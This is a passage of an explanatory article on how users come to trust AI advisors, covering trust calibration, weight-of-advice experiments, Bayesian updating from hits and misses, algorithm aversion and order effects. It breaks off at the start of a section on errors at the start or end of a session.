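# How users form trust in AI advisors from a few memorable successes

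## What it would mean to judge an AI advisor by its track record

An AI advisor is any system that gives recommendations or answers that a person may accept or reject, such as a cockpit alarm, a sales-forecasting formula or a chatbot. Psychologists and engineers were studying how people decide how far to trust such systems long before chatbots existed. One possibility is that people rely on a few memorable successes and give little weight to the system's overall record.

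Suppose a user has asked a chatbot twenty questions over a month and fifteen of the answers were right. She checked only a few of them and has forgotten most. The one success she remembers is the evening when the chatbot worked out, from a vague description, why her boiler kept shutting down. Now she wants to ask whether she can take two medicines together, and she must decide how much to trust the answer. A track record is the full count of an advisor's hits (right answers) and misses (wrong ones) on a stated kind of question. This chatbot was right 75% of the time, but none of the twenty questions concerned medicines.

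### Trust, reliance, calibration and resolution

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the advice, moving her own answer towards it or paying for it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because she has no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Studies of AI advice usually measure trust with a rating, such as the user's estimate of the percentage chance that the next answer will be right, which can be compared directly with accuracy.

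Calibration is how closely trust matches the advisor's actual accuracy overall. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities. Resolution is how well trust rises and falls with accuracy from one advisor, task or answer to another. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Lee and See use "specificity" for how well trust distinguishes the parts of a system or follows changes in its capability over time, but resolution in the broad sense includes specificity.

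Average trust, calibration, resolution and reliance can change separately. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of cooking questions and 50% of tax questions right, and a user asks equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is 70%. At first she gives it a 70% chance of being right on either topic, so she has perfect calibration but no resolution. After noticing that it struggles with tax, she changes her ratings to 90% for cooking and 50% for tax. Her resolution is now complete, while her average trust and calibration are unchanged. Next, the company replaces the model, and accuracy drops ten points on both topics. She keeps the same ratings, so she now overtrusts it by ten points. If she had read about the change that day and lowered both ratings by ten points, her trust would have fallen but her calibration would have stayed perfect. Finally, the night before a filing deadline, she can't reach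 her accountant and copies into the form a tax answer that she thinks has no more than a 50% chance of being right, which increases her reliance but not her trust.

People sometimes rely on an advisor they don't trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, students called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because it was the only help available at two in the morning. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A study that measures only trust ratings may therefore overstate how much behaviour has changed.

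High reliance on an advisor does not show that a user has good judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. A user who accepts everything from an advisor that is 90% accurate will be right 90% of the time but will also accept all of its errors.

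### The standard advice experiment

Much of the evidence on reliance comes from one procedure, which psychologists call the judge–advisor system. A participant answers a question, sees an advisor's answer to the same question, and then gives a final answer, which may or may not differ from the first. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, give the usual measure of how far the advice moved the participant:

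weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant first estimates the distance from Lisbon to Warsaw at 2,000 kilometres, the advisor says 2,800, and she settles on 2,200. She has moved 200 of the 800 kilometres between the two answers, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 2,000 and 1 if she had adopted 2,800. A final answer of 1,900 gives a negative value, which researchers commonly recode as 0, and one of 3,000 gives 1.25, which they recode as 1. If the advisor had also said 2,000, the formula would divide by zero and the trial would be dropped. This happened about 1% of the time in Haran and Weisel's experiments. Where it happens more often, the measure misses the trust an advisor may well gain by agreeing with you.

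When an advisor's estimate is independent of yours and equally good, it is sensible to average the two, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give it less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. These figures show that reputation affects reliance, but they show much less about the effect of track records, because in most of these experiments participants learned of the advisor's quality from a description and not from watching it succeed and fail.

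Such averages also hide what individuals do. A mean weight of 0.4 could come from ten people who each move 40% of the way towards the advice, or from four who adopt it outright and six who ignore it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. They found that compromise was the most common response overall, but that in some studies participants declined the advice more often than they compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare. This matters for a test of trust in AI because a striking success might make a few users adopt all the advice and leave the rest where they were.

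Studies of AI advisors use much the same procedure. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers identical advice, labelled for some as coming from a person and for others as coming from an AI, and told everyone that the source was 80% accurate. The label affected how often people used the advice, but it made little difference to how much those who used it changed their answers. Participants never learned which answers were right, so their behaviour reflects the stated accuracy and their prior beliefs, not the advisor's track record.

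Many questions people ask a chatbot don't have numerical answers. When users choose among options, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the user changed to the AI's choice. A high switch rate is good when the AI is right and bad when it is wrong, so those cases have to be counted separately.

Both measures are affected by more than the advisor's accuracy. In Haran and Weisel's study, participants first played a money game in which their future advisor had handed over either ten points or one. They gave more weight to advice from advisors who had handed over ten, even though generosity in the game had nothing to do with the estimates. To isolate the effect of a track record, an experimenter has to repeat the sequence many times with the same advisor, control how often it is right, and decide whether to tell participants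 the correct answer afterwards. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did this with conversations instead of estimates. Their participants answered thirty reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot, and could change their answer after each discussion. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

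### A user who keeps full score

Judging whether people depart from an advisor's track record requires a benchmark for following it. The usual benchmark is a hypothetical user who remembers every answer and weighs each one correctly. She starts with a prior, her belief about the advisor's accuracy before she sees any evidence. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes how such beliefs form before anyone uses a system, for example from marketing, and how experience then revises them. The prior has a level and a strength, and both can be expressed as a count of imagined past answers. A prior of 8 correct and 2 incorrect answers puts accuracy at 80%, and she holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers.

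From there she only counts. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, write the rule as

estimate = (S × p + hits) / (S + hits + misses)

where p is the prior estimate and S its strength in imagined answers. Statisticians call this the Beta-binomial model. With p at 80% and S at 10, five hits in a row raise the estimate to 13/15, or 87%. One miss then lowers it to 13/16, or 81%. If the miss comes first, the path looks quite different and ends in the same place:

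| Answers seen | Five hits, then a miss | A miss, then five hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 82% | 73% |
| 2 | 83% | 75% |
| 3 | 85% | 77% |
| 4 | 86% | 79% |
| 5 | 87% | 80% |
| 6 | 81% | 81% |

The single miss undoes most of the gain from five hits, even though this user has no bias. When she expects a hit, she learns much more from a miss than from a hit. If her estimate starts at 80%, a first miss lowers it by 7.3 points, four times the 1.8 points that a first hit adds. Anyone who finds that users lower their ratings sharply after an error has to subtract the drop an unbiased user would make before calling the rest an overreaction.

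How far the estimate should move also depends on S. A user whose prior is worth 80 hits and 20 misses also starts at 80%, but the same five hits take her only to 81%. So an experimenter who sees a rating barely move cannot tell a stubborn user from one with a strong prior unless she has measured the prior's strength. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured it by asking participants before each task how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer was correct, and if it was wrong. Under the counting rule, the gap between the two replies equals 1/(S + 1). Replies of 84% and 64% imply a prior worth four answers, whereas 82% and 73% imply one worth about ten. But some participants gave replies that fit no prior, such as a higher estimate after a miss than after a hit, and for part of the data the researchers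 had to assume a value of S. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the counting rule.

The benchmark measures how well people revise their beliefs, not how accurate those beliefs were at the start. Suppose a user starts out convinced that a chatbot is 95% accurate, and holds that belief as strongly as if she had already seen a hundred answers. If she then sees five correct answers and five wrong ones and updates perfectly, her estimate falls only to 91%, which may still be far from the chatbot's true accuracy. The rule also works only if the chatbot's accuracy is constant, whether one answer is correct doesn't depend on whether another is, and all the questions are of one kind. If a chatbot is strong on cooking and weak on tax, a user needs to track its accuracy on each subject separately.

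Even a user who keeps perfect score learns an advisor's accuracy slowly. An advisor that is 80% accurate gets ten answers out of ten right about 11% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time. Nearly a quarter of its users would thus see either a perfect record or one that seems mediocre in their first ten questions. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence by how much more probable an observation is if the advisor is good than if it is poor. Ten hits out of ten are about 110 times as probable from an 80% advisor as from one that guesses between two options, so they all but rule out guessing. They are only 3.2 times as probable from a 90% advisor as from an 80% one. For that comparison, a single hit has a ratio of 1.1 if the user records only that it was right, however brilliant the answer was. The user with the boiler has twenty answers to judge by, and an 80%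 advisor would get fifteen or fewer of them right 37% of the time. Even after a hundred answers, the observed share of hits would typically miss the true accuracy by about four points. Few people count that far, so some reliance on small samples is unavoidable, and a user can misjudge an advisor through bad luck alone.

### The claim as six premises

The idea that users form trust from a few memorable successes combines several psychological claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

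1. Users weigh hits and misses unequally. Because the full-score user also reacts more to a miss when she expects a hit, equal treatment means moving the same fraction of her step in both cases. If people do that, the premise is wrong. The direction of any inequality matters as well: extra weight on misses would confirm the premise and count against the idea that successes build trust.

2. Order matters. This fails if people who see the same hits and misses in different orders finish with the same trust. The test is fair only where accuracy stays fixed and users know it. When companies keep replacing the model behind a chatbot, it is sensible to give recent answers more weight.

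3. Striking answers stay in memory better than plain ones, and people judge accuracy by what they remember. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people estimate how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind. A recall test in which plain and striking hits came back equally often would refute the first half. The second half could fail on its own. A user might revise her opinion after each answer and then forget the answer, in which case her opinion could follow the count even though her memories do not.

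4. One success passes for a sign of general ability. If a hit on one kind of question left trust on other kinds unchanged, this would be false. Some spread is reasonable, since skill at one task is often evidence of skill at another. The premise needs trust to spread further than accuracy does.

5. Users often cannot tell a hit from a miss. Evidence against it would be trust that tracked accuracy without any ground-truth feedback. Jones and colleagues found the opposite, as their participants relied more on the accurate chatbot only when they learned the correct answers. The consequences can be large without any trick of memory. If the user with twenty answers noticed only two of the five misses, her honest tally would be 18 out of 20, and with a prior of 8 hits and 2 misses she would arrive at 87% instead of 77%.

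6. Reliance follows the resulting impression. It would be wrong if people changed their ratings and went on accepting advice at the same rate. The evidence so far is mixed. In the experiment on multi-task interaction, Biswas and colleagues found that a participant's belief about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether she let it answer for her, though confidence in her own ability pulled the other way. The low correlation that Patton and Wickens report seems to contradict this, but it compares one person with another. Someone who is cautious by temperament may still rely more on an advisor in the weeks when she trusts it more.

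The third premise, salience, most distinguishes the claim. Salience is how strongly an event draws attention or comes to mind, apart from what it shows about accuracy. Only this premise explains why it matters that the successes are memorable. Unequal weighting and order effects would distort trust even if every answer were equally dull, and undetected errors would inflate trust even for a user with perfect recall.

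### Isolating salience

To test whether a brilliant answer earns extra trust because it is memorable, compare users who have seen one with users who have not, keeping the number of hits and the number of misses the same in both groups. Otherwise, the users who saw the brilliant answer will also have seen one more hit. A full-score user with the prior above would rise from 80% to 82% after any hit, brilliant or routine, so a gap of that size between the groups would not be evidence that memory affects trust.

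Judging an advisor by its track record also means accounting for how hard the questions were. Brilliant answers tend to be answers to hard questions, and getting a hard question right can be better evidence of a good advisor. Suppose a good advisor gets 60% of hard questions right and a poor one 20%, while on easy questions the figures are 95% and 85%. The good advisor is then three times as likely as the poor one to get a hard question right, but only 1.1 times as likely to get an easy one right, so a user would be reasoning well to give the hard success more weight. Errors on easy questions are more informative in this example, because the poor advisor is three times as likely as the good one to get an easy question wrong but only twice as likely to get a hard one wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a design that varies the number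 of errors participants saw (one, three or five, for instance) separately from whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks. The researchers measured how much participants bid for the tool, and predicted in advance that errors on easy tasks would do more damage because they are more surprising. A result in that direction would be equally compatible with salience and sound inference, since difficulty changes both how striking an error is and how much it reveals about the tool.

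A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same ten answers to the same questions in the same order, with seven hits and three misses. A random draw would make the fourth answer, a hit, worth fifty dollars to one group and the usual fifty cents to the other. The larger payment makes the answer hard to forget but gives no information about the advisor's accuracy. With a prior of 8 hits and 2 misses, a user who counts every answer ends at 15/20, or 75%, in either group. If the fifty-dollar group ends up trusting the advisor more, the difference can't be due to the count. It might be due to a better mood, so a third group should win fifty dollars in a raffle unrelated to the answers.

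## Do failures change trust more than successes?

A few successes can build trust only if users give successes at least as much weight as failures. Researchers who measure trust after every answer usually find that a failure changes it more than a success does. The full-score user also reacts more to a failure than to a success when she expects a success, so the difference is a bias only if it is larger than hers.

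### Trust after each answer

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people rate their trust in an automated aid 40 times. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people to make the pictures harder to remember. In each trial, they saw two images, chose the one they thought they had seen before, and then learned which one the aid recommended. They gave a final answer and found out whether it was right, which also told them whether the aid was right, since there were only two images. They then marked their trust on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

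| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Every kind of miss lowered trust more than any kind of hit raised it. Among people who were wrong both before and after the advice, a miss lowered trust by 4.2 points and a hit raised it by 1.6. Among those who were right both times, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2. A miss therefore lowered trust by roughly as much as three hits raised it.

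Misses lowered trust more when the participant ended up with the wrong answer (5.0 points against 3.7, among people whose first answer was right). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, or judging a decision by its outcome. But the participants who ended up wrong had given up a correct answer to follow the aid, so they probably trusted it more at that moment and had more trust to lose.

A hit raised trust by 1.9 points on a 100-point scale when the participant's own first answer had been wrong, compared with 1.2 points otherwise. These hits are the experiment's closest match to the chatbot that diagnosed the boiler, since the aid supplied something the user could not. Even so, they raised trust only about half as much as the mildest kind of miss lowered it. The extra gain may also be the credit the aid was due for answering a hard question, since participants tend to go wrong on the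 harder pictures.

Earlier experiments with rarer failures produced the same pattern. In one that Yang and colleagues describe, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply both times it failed. Yet people's reliance on automation stayed much the same. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use* that the operators rarely switched between automatic and manual control after a failure.

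*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. People formed opinions of an advisor quickly but revised them unevenly, which suggests that human advisors, too, lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

### Why a miss should often count for more

A user can weigh every answer correctly and still lose more trust from one failure than she gains from one success. Suppose she knows that an advisor is either 95% or 70% accurate and thinks the two equally likely. A correct answer is 0.95/0.70 = 1.36 times as likely from the better advisor, while a wrong answer is 0.30/0.05 = 6 times as likely from the worse one. After one wrong answer, the chance that she has the better advisor falls from 50% to 14%. It takes about six correct answers to bring it back to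 50%, because 1.36 to the sixth power is a little over 6.

The argument depends on the advisor being right most of the time. If a good racing tipster picks the winner 30% of the time and a bad one 5%, a correct tip is 6 times as likely from the good tipster, while a wrong tip is only 1.36 times as likely from the bad one. One correct tip should therefore outweigh five wrong ones. When questions are so hard that even good advisors usually fail, a reasonable user would build her trust on a few successes. In a mathematical model of an expert whose reputation depends on results, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) explicitly require failures to be at least as informative as successes. Under that condition, which the tipster example does not meet, the expert needs a stronger signal to give the advice as her reputation improves.

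Participants in the memory experiment reacted about three times as strongly to misses as to hits, which was, if anything, slightly lenient compared with the full-score user. Her trust falls after a miss by m/(1 − m) times as much as it rises after a hit, where m is her current estimate of the advisor's accuracy. That ratio is 2.3 at 70%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%, and the aids in the experiment averaged 80%. Trust in an 80% accurate aid can level off only if four hits together add as much as one miss takes away, which also gives a ratio of 4. The comparison is rough because the top of the experiment's scale meant "I trust it completely", not a 100% chance of being right.

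The full-score user would also show a much larger imbalance with the 90% aid than with the 70% aid. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's accuracy on the size of the changes, but with 75 people divided among three groups, they could easily have missed one. If the amounts people add and subtract don't depend on the aid's accuracy, their trust will eventually drift towards the top of the scale for any aid that is right more than about three-quarters of the time, and towards the bottom for any that is worse.

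Over 40 trials, though, trust followed accuracy well. It finished at 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produced a 25-point difference in trust. On a twelve-item questionnaire afterwards, the difference was only 14 points. These participants received feedback on every answer and had to reconsider their trust each time, which few chatbot users do. Under those conditions, reacting strongly to individual failures did not stop people from learning the overall record.

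To separate bias from sound inference, an experimenter could tell participants that an advisor is either 95% or 70% accurate, show them its answers one at a time, and ask after each how likely it is to be the 95% one. About six hits should offset one miss, so a biased participant would need noticeably more. The experimenter could then repeat the test with an advisor that is either 30% or 5% accurate. Participants who reason soundly would now respond more strongly to hits, while those who generally dwell on failure would still respond more strongly to misses. If participants bring their own expectations, the experimenter would first have to measure them, as Biswas and colleagues did.

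### Forecasters who watched an algorithm err

Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm that is more accurate than the alternative, especially after seeing it make mistakes. The name comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers. They read the application details of past business students and forecast each student's performance as a percentile of the class. The researchers also had a statistical model based on the same kind of data, and told participants that thoughtful analysts had built it.

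One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw each student's true percentile. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and got the same feedback. A third group saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

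In Study 2, everyone saw both sets of forecasts. Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Study 4 used the task about students again, but participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. The table gives the average errors people saw when they watched both forecasters. It also gives average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. "Unseen" means participants had seen no forecasts, and "seen" means they had watched only the forecaster in question, except in Study 2, where it means they had watched both.

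| Study | People | Model's error | Human's error | Confidence in model, unseen → seen | Confidence in human, unseen → seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 3.04 → 2.49 | 2.70 → 2.47 |
| 2 | 206 | 22.6 percentiles | 29.1 percentiles | no unseen group → 2.77 | no unseen group → 2.85 |
| 3a | 410 | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | 3.40 → 3.34 | 2.85 → 2.90 |
| 3b | 1,036 | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 3.75 → 3.34 | 2.92 → 2.78 |
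| 4 | 354 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 3.30 → 2.86 | 3.11 → 2.79 |

In all four studies that included a group who had not seen the model perform, people who had seen it were less likely to bet on it. Watching the human did not significantly reduce bets on the human. People who watched both were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. The size of the effect varied. In Study 3b, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had. In Study 3a, the drop among people who had seen the model beat them was too small to be statistically significant.

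Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Their experiments don't quite test that, because the model's mistakes were smaller than the humans'. People also expected more of the model to begin with. In Study 1, participants estimated how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth, and the bonuses show how often each did.

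| | Model | Participant's own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with no forecasts seen | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate after watching only that forecaster | 28% | 27% |
| Estimate after watching both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual | 18% | 14% |

People were too optimistic about the model, whether or not they had watched it. Watching it lowered the average estimate by 18 points but still left it 10 points too high. People who had seen the model err therefore had more accurate beliefs about it than people who hadn't, and much of the confidence they lost had been unwarranted.

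Participants revised their opinion of the model more than their opinion of themselves. After fifteen forecasts, their estimate for the model had moved about 64% of the way from its starting point to the truth, and their estimate for themselves about 42%. The counting rule would produce this result if their starting belief about the model was worth eight or nine observations and their starting belief about themselves about twenty. People have known their own judgement for longer than they have known a model an experimenter has just described, so a stronger prior about themselves would not be surprising, and the difference need not be a bias.

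The bets are harder to defend. After seeing the model's forecasts and their own, participants in Study 1 still estimated that the model would succeed more often than they would. They gave these estimates after placing their bets, when they had a reason to understate the model's chances. Yet across the studies, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human, as did most people who were equally confident in the two. Seeing the model err reduced bets on it by more than the drop in confidence could explain. In Study 1, betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts.

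People's confidence in their own forecasts is part of the explanation. In Study 2, the researchers paid some participants for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of within five. This easier target raised participants' confidence in their own forecasts from 2.67 to 3.20. It also made them less likely to choose the model, even though their confidence in the model stayed about the same.

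Dzindolet and colleagues describe an even more lopsided result. Students looked at 200 slides of terrain for about three-quarters of a second each, judged whether a soldier was hiding there, and then saw an automated detector's verdict. Some later learned how many errors they had made and how many the detector had made. All then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own. In one such experiment, nearly a quarter of participants explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

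In a similar experiment, students saw the detector's verdict before giving their own and showed the opposite tendency. They were more likely to err by following the detector when it was wrong (27% of the time) than by ignoring it when it was right (13%). Whether people rely on a machine too much or too little depends partly on whether they have already committed to an answer.

### Do machines pay more for the same mistake?

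A direct comparison requires the person and the machine to perform equally well. Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, came closer to this in a brain-scanning experiment with 25 participants. In each trial, participants bet a dollar on whether a given person or algorithm would correctly predict the next movement of a simulated share price. Each person and algorithm had a fixed chance of being right, which participants had to learn from experience.

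Overall, earlier hits and misses affected later bets equally for people and algorithms. A difference appeared only when the researchers separated predictions the participant would probably have made herself from those she would not. When she agreed with a prediction, a person gained more trust than an algorithm for being right and lost less for being wrong. She may have excused a person, but not an algorithm, for a mistake she thought anyone sensible would have made. That excuse was unjustified in this task because an adviser's accuracy was unrelated to her own opinion. The differences were barely statistically significant, so the finding needs testing in a larger sample.

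Psychologists have offered two opposite explanations for why people might judge machines more harshly than humans. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Einhorn argued in 1986 that people accept that algorithms will err but believe humans can be perfect. The other explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so an error shocks them. Study 3b of *Algorithm Aversion* favours the second explanation. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The real figures were 6 and 2. Even after watching the model work, people expected it to get 15 exactly right.

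It is logical for a user who expects perfection to lose trust sharply after a failure. If she is certain that a machine never errs, one error proves her wrong, and no number of later successes can restore the belief. If her belief is slightly weaker, and she thinks the machine is either 99.9% or 90% accurate, a single error is 100 times as likely at the lower accuracy. Her mistake is in what she expected, but an experimenter who looks only at how far her trust fell would blame her reasoning.

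### Before the first error

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people when they had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which suggests that they don't simply dislike algorithms. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, labelled as coming either from an algorithm or from other people. Weight of advice, which measures how far people moved their estimates toward the advice, was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. It was 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of song rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer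 the human advice.

Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion* without showing anyone's performance. Of the participants, 88% bet on the algorithm over another participant's forecast, and 66% bet on it over their own. They were about equally confident in the algorithm either way, so the lower figure reflects greater confidence in themselves. Seventy US national security professionals, who forecast more often in their jobs than the lay participants did, gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay participants'.

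These results fit with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also tended to favour the model, or were at least indifferent, before they saw it perform. Appreciation refers to users' initial trust and aversion to how that trust changes after errors. Users who start with high trust are also likely to lose more of it, while a few successes can win over those who expect little.

### How far the aversion extends

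Later experiments have found conditions in which people keep using an algorithm that errs. In a series reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants learned the size of an AI or human forecaster's previous error. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller or the human's became larger. Participants did not abandon the AI when the two errors were equal, or merely because it did worse than they had expected. They stopped using it when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, which is a sensible rule for choosing between two forecasters.

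That rule doesn't explain every result in the original studies. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts thought their own would miss by about 8 ranks on average, and the model missed by 4.4. People who watched the model still thought it more accurate than themselves, yet they bet on it less. How they learned about the errors may matter. Dietvorst's participants watched individual forecasts go wrong, whereas a stated error size is easier to compare directly. An experiment that presented the same record both ways would show whether this explains the difference.

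People may also prefer human forecasts because their accuracy varies more. Research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* summarises, suggests that people will accept a higher chance of a very bad forecast in return for a higher chance of a very good one. This would explain why someone might reject a forecaster they know is better on average. It fits Study 3b poorly, though, because participants there thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

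People can learn an algorithm's accuracy quickly when they only have to judge it and have no stake in their own forecasts. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, participants watched computer algorithms perform a simple attention task. The researchers varied each algorithm's reliability and how credible it was made to seem. Participants' ratings soon settled on the actual reliability, and they stopped paying attention to the apparent credibility.

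As of 2026, evidence from several kinds of task supports the finding that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. The evidence that people are especially intolerant of machine errors is weaker. Much of the lost trust is a reasonable response to high expectations, and some of the lost reliance comes from people's preference for their own judgement. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) treats reactions to failure as one of several causes, alongside the wish for control, moral or emotional objections, and a belief that human experts have unique skills. Expectations also mattered in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), where people tried to spot deepfakes with an AI's help and their willingness to agree with it changed with how capable they expected it to be.

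Successes can do little to raise people's trust in an AI. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a university timetable with a human advisor. In some versions the advisor overlooked an invalid course and an AI system caught the mistake, so the final timetable was correct. Participants trusted the advisor less after the error, but they did not trust the AI more for correcting it. If impressive successes build trust, catching an expert's mistake in plain view should have raised it. But each participant saw only one consultation and dealt mainly with the advisor, and the AI never made an error, so the experiment cannot show whether a failure by the AI would have changed trust in it more than the correction did.

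## Streaks, first impressions and last impressions

When an advisor's accuracy is constant, a user who counts every hit and miss will reach the same estimate of it whatever order they come in. An experimenter can test whether real users judge by the total by randomly assigning two groups to see the same hits and misses in different orders. If the groups end with different levels of trust, they are not judging by the total. The experimenter doesn't need to measure anyone's prior beliefs, because random assignment makes them the same on average in both groups.

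People show a primacy effect when they give too much weight to earlier information, and a recency effect when they give too much to later information. Under the peak-end rule, which psychologists first described for pain and pleasure, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it lasted. For an AI advisor, the peak might be its worst mistake or its best answer, so of the three, this rule is closest to the idea that a few memorable successes build trust.

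Order should matter when the advisor may have changed. Suppose a user with a prior of 8 hits and 2 misses sees five misses and then five hits. If the chatbot's accuracy has stayed the same, she should estimate it at 13/20, or 65%. But if she knows that the company replaced the model after the fifth answer, and her prior fits the new model too, she should add only the last five answers to her prior, which gives 13/15, or 87%. If the hits had come first, she would get 8/15, or 53%, so a user without any bias can show a recency effect of more than 30 points.

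Trust ratings taken partway through a session can also mislead, because a user who has seen only the misses should trust the advisor less than one who has seen only the hits. Their ratings can be compared fairly only after both have seen all the hits and misses.

### When early or late evidence wins

The best-known account of order effects is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that a person who gives an estimate after each piece of evidence starts from her current belief and adjusts it. The same bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Ibrahim and Shehata call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (1993), and add that good news raises a strong belief less than a weak one.

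A simple version of the model shows where the recency effect comes from. Each miss removes a fifth of a user's current trust, and each hit closes a fifth of the gap between her trust and 100%. If she starts at 80%, five hits raise her trust to 93%, and a miss then lowers it to 75%. If the miss comes first, her trust falls to 64%, and five hits then raise it to 88%, which is 13 points higher than when the miss came last.

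Her reaction to any one answer is not obviously unreasonable. At 80%, a miss takes away 16 points and a hit adds 4, the same four-to-one ratio as for the full-score user. But the full-score user's steps get smaller as evidence accumulates, while this user's do not, so each new answer partly overwrites the old ones. Order matters only when the evidence is mixed. If all the evidence is good but some of it is stronger, the gap to 100% shrinks by the same fractions in any order, so the result is the same.

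*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that support the prediction for mixed evidence. Participants showed recency effects, which were larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart in value. The effects remained after training meant to help participants understand the task.

Primacy can arise in two ways in Hogarth and Einhorn's model. When people give only one judgement at the end, and the evidence is short and simple, they form an impression from the first items and adjust it too little for the rest. In a long series, they respond less and less to each new item. If the items are complex, people tend to work through them one at a time even when nobody asks for a running estimate, which produces recency instead. An experimenter can therefore influence which effect appears by choosing how often to ask for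 ratings and how long to make the session.

### Errors at the start or at the end

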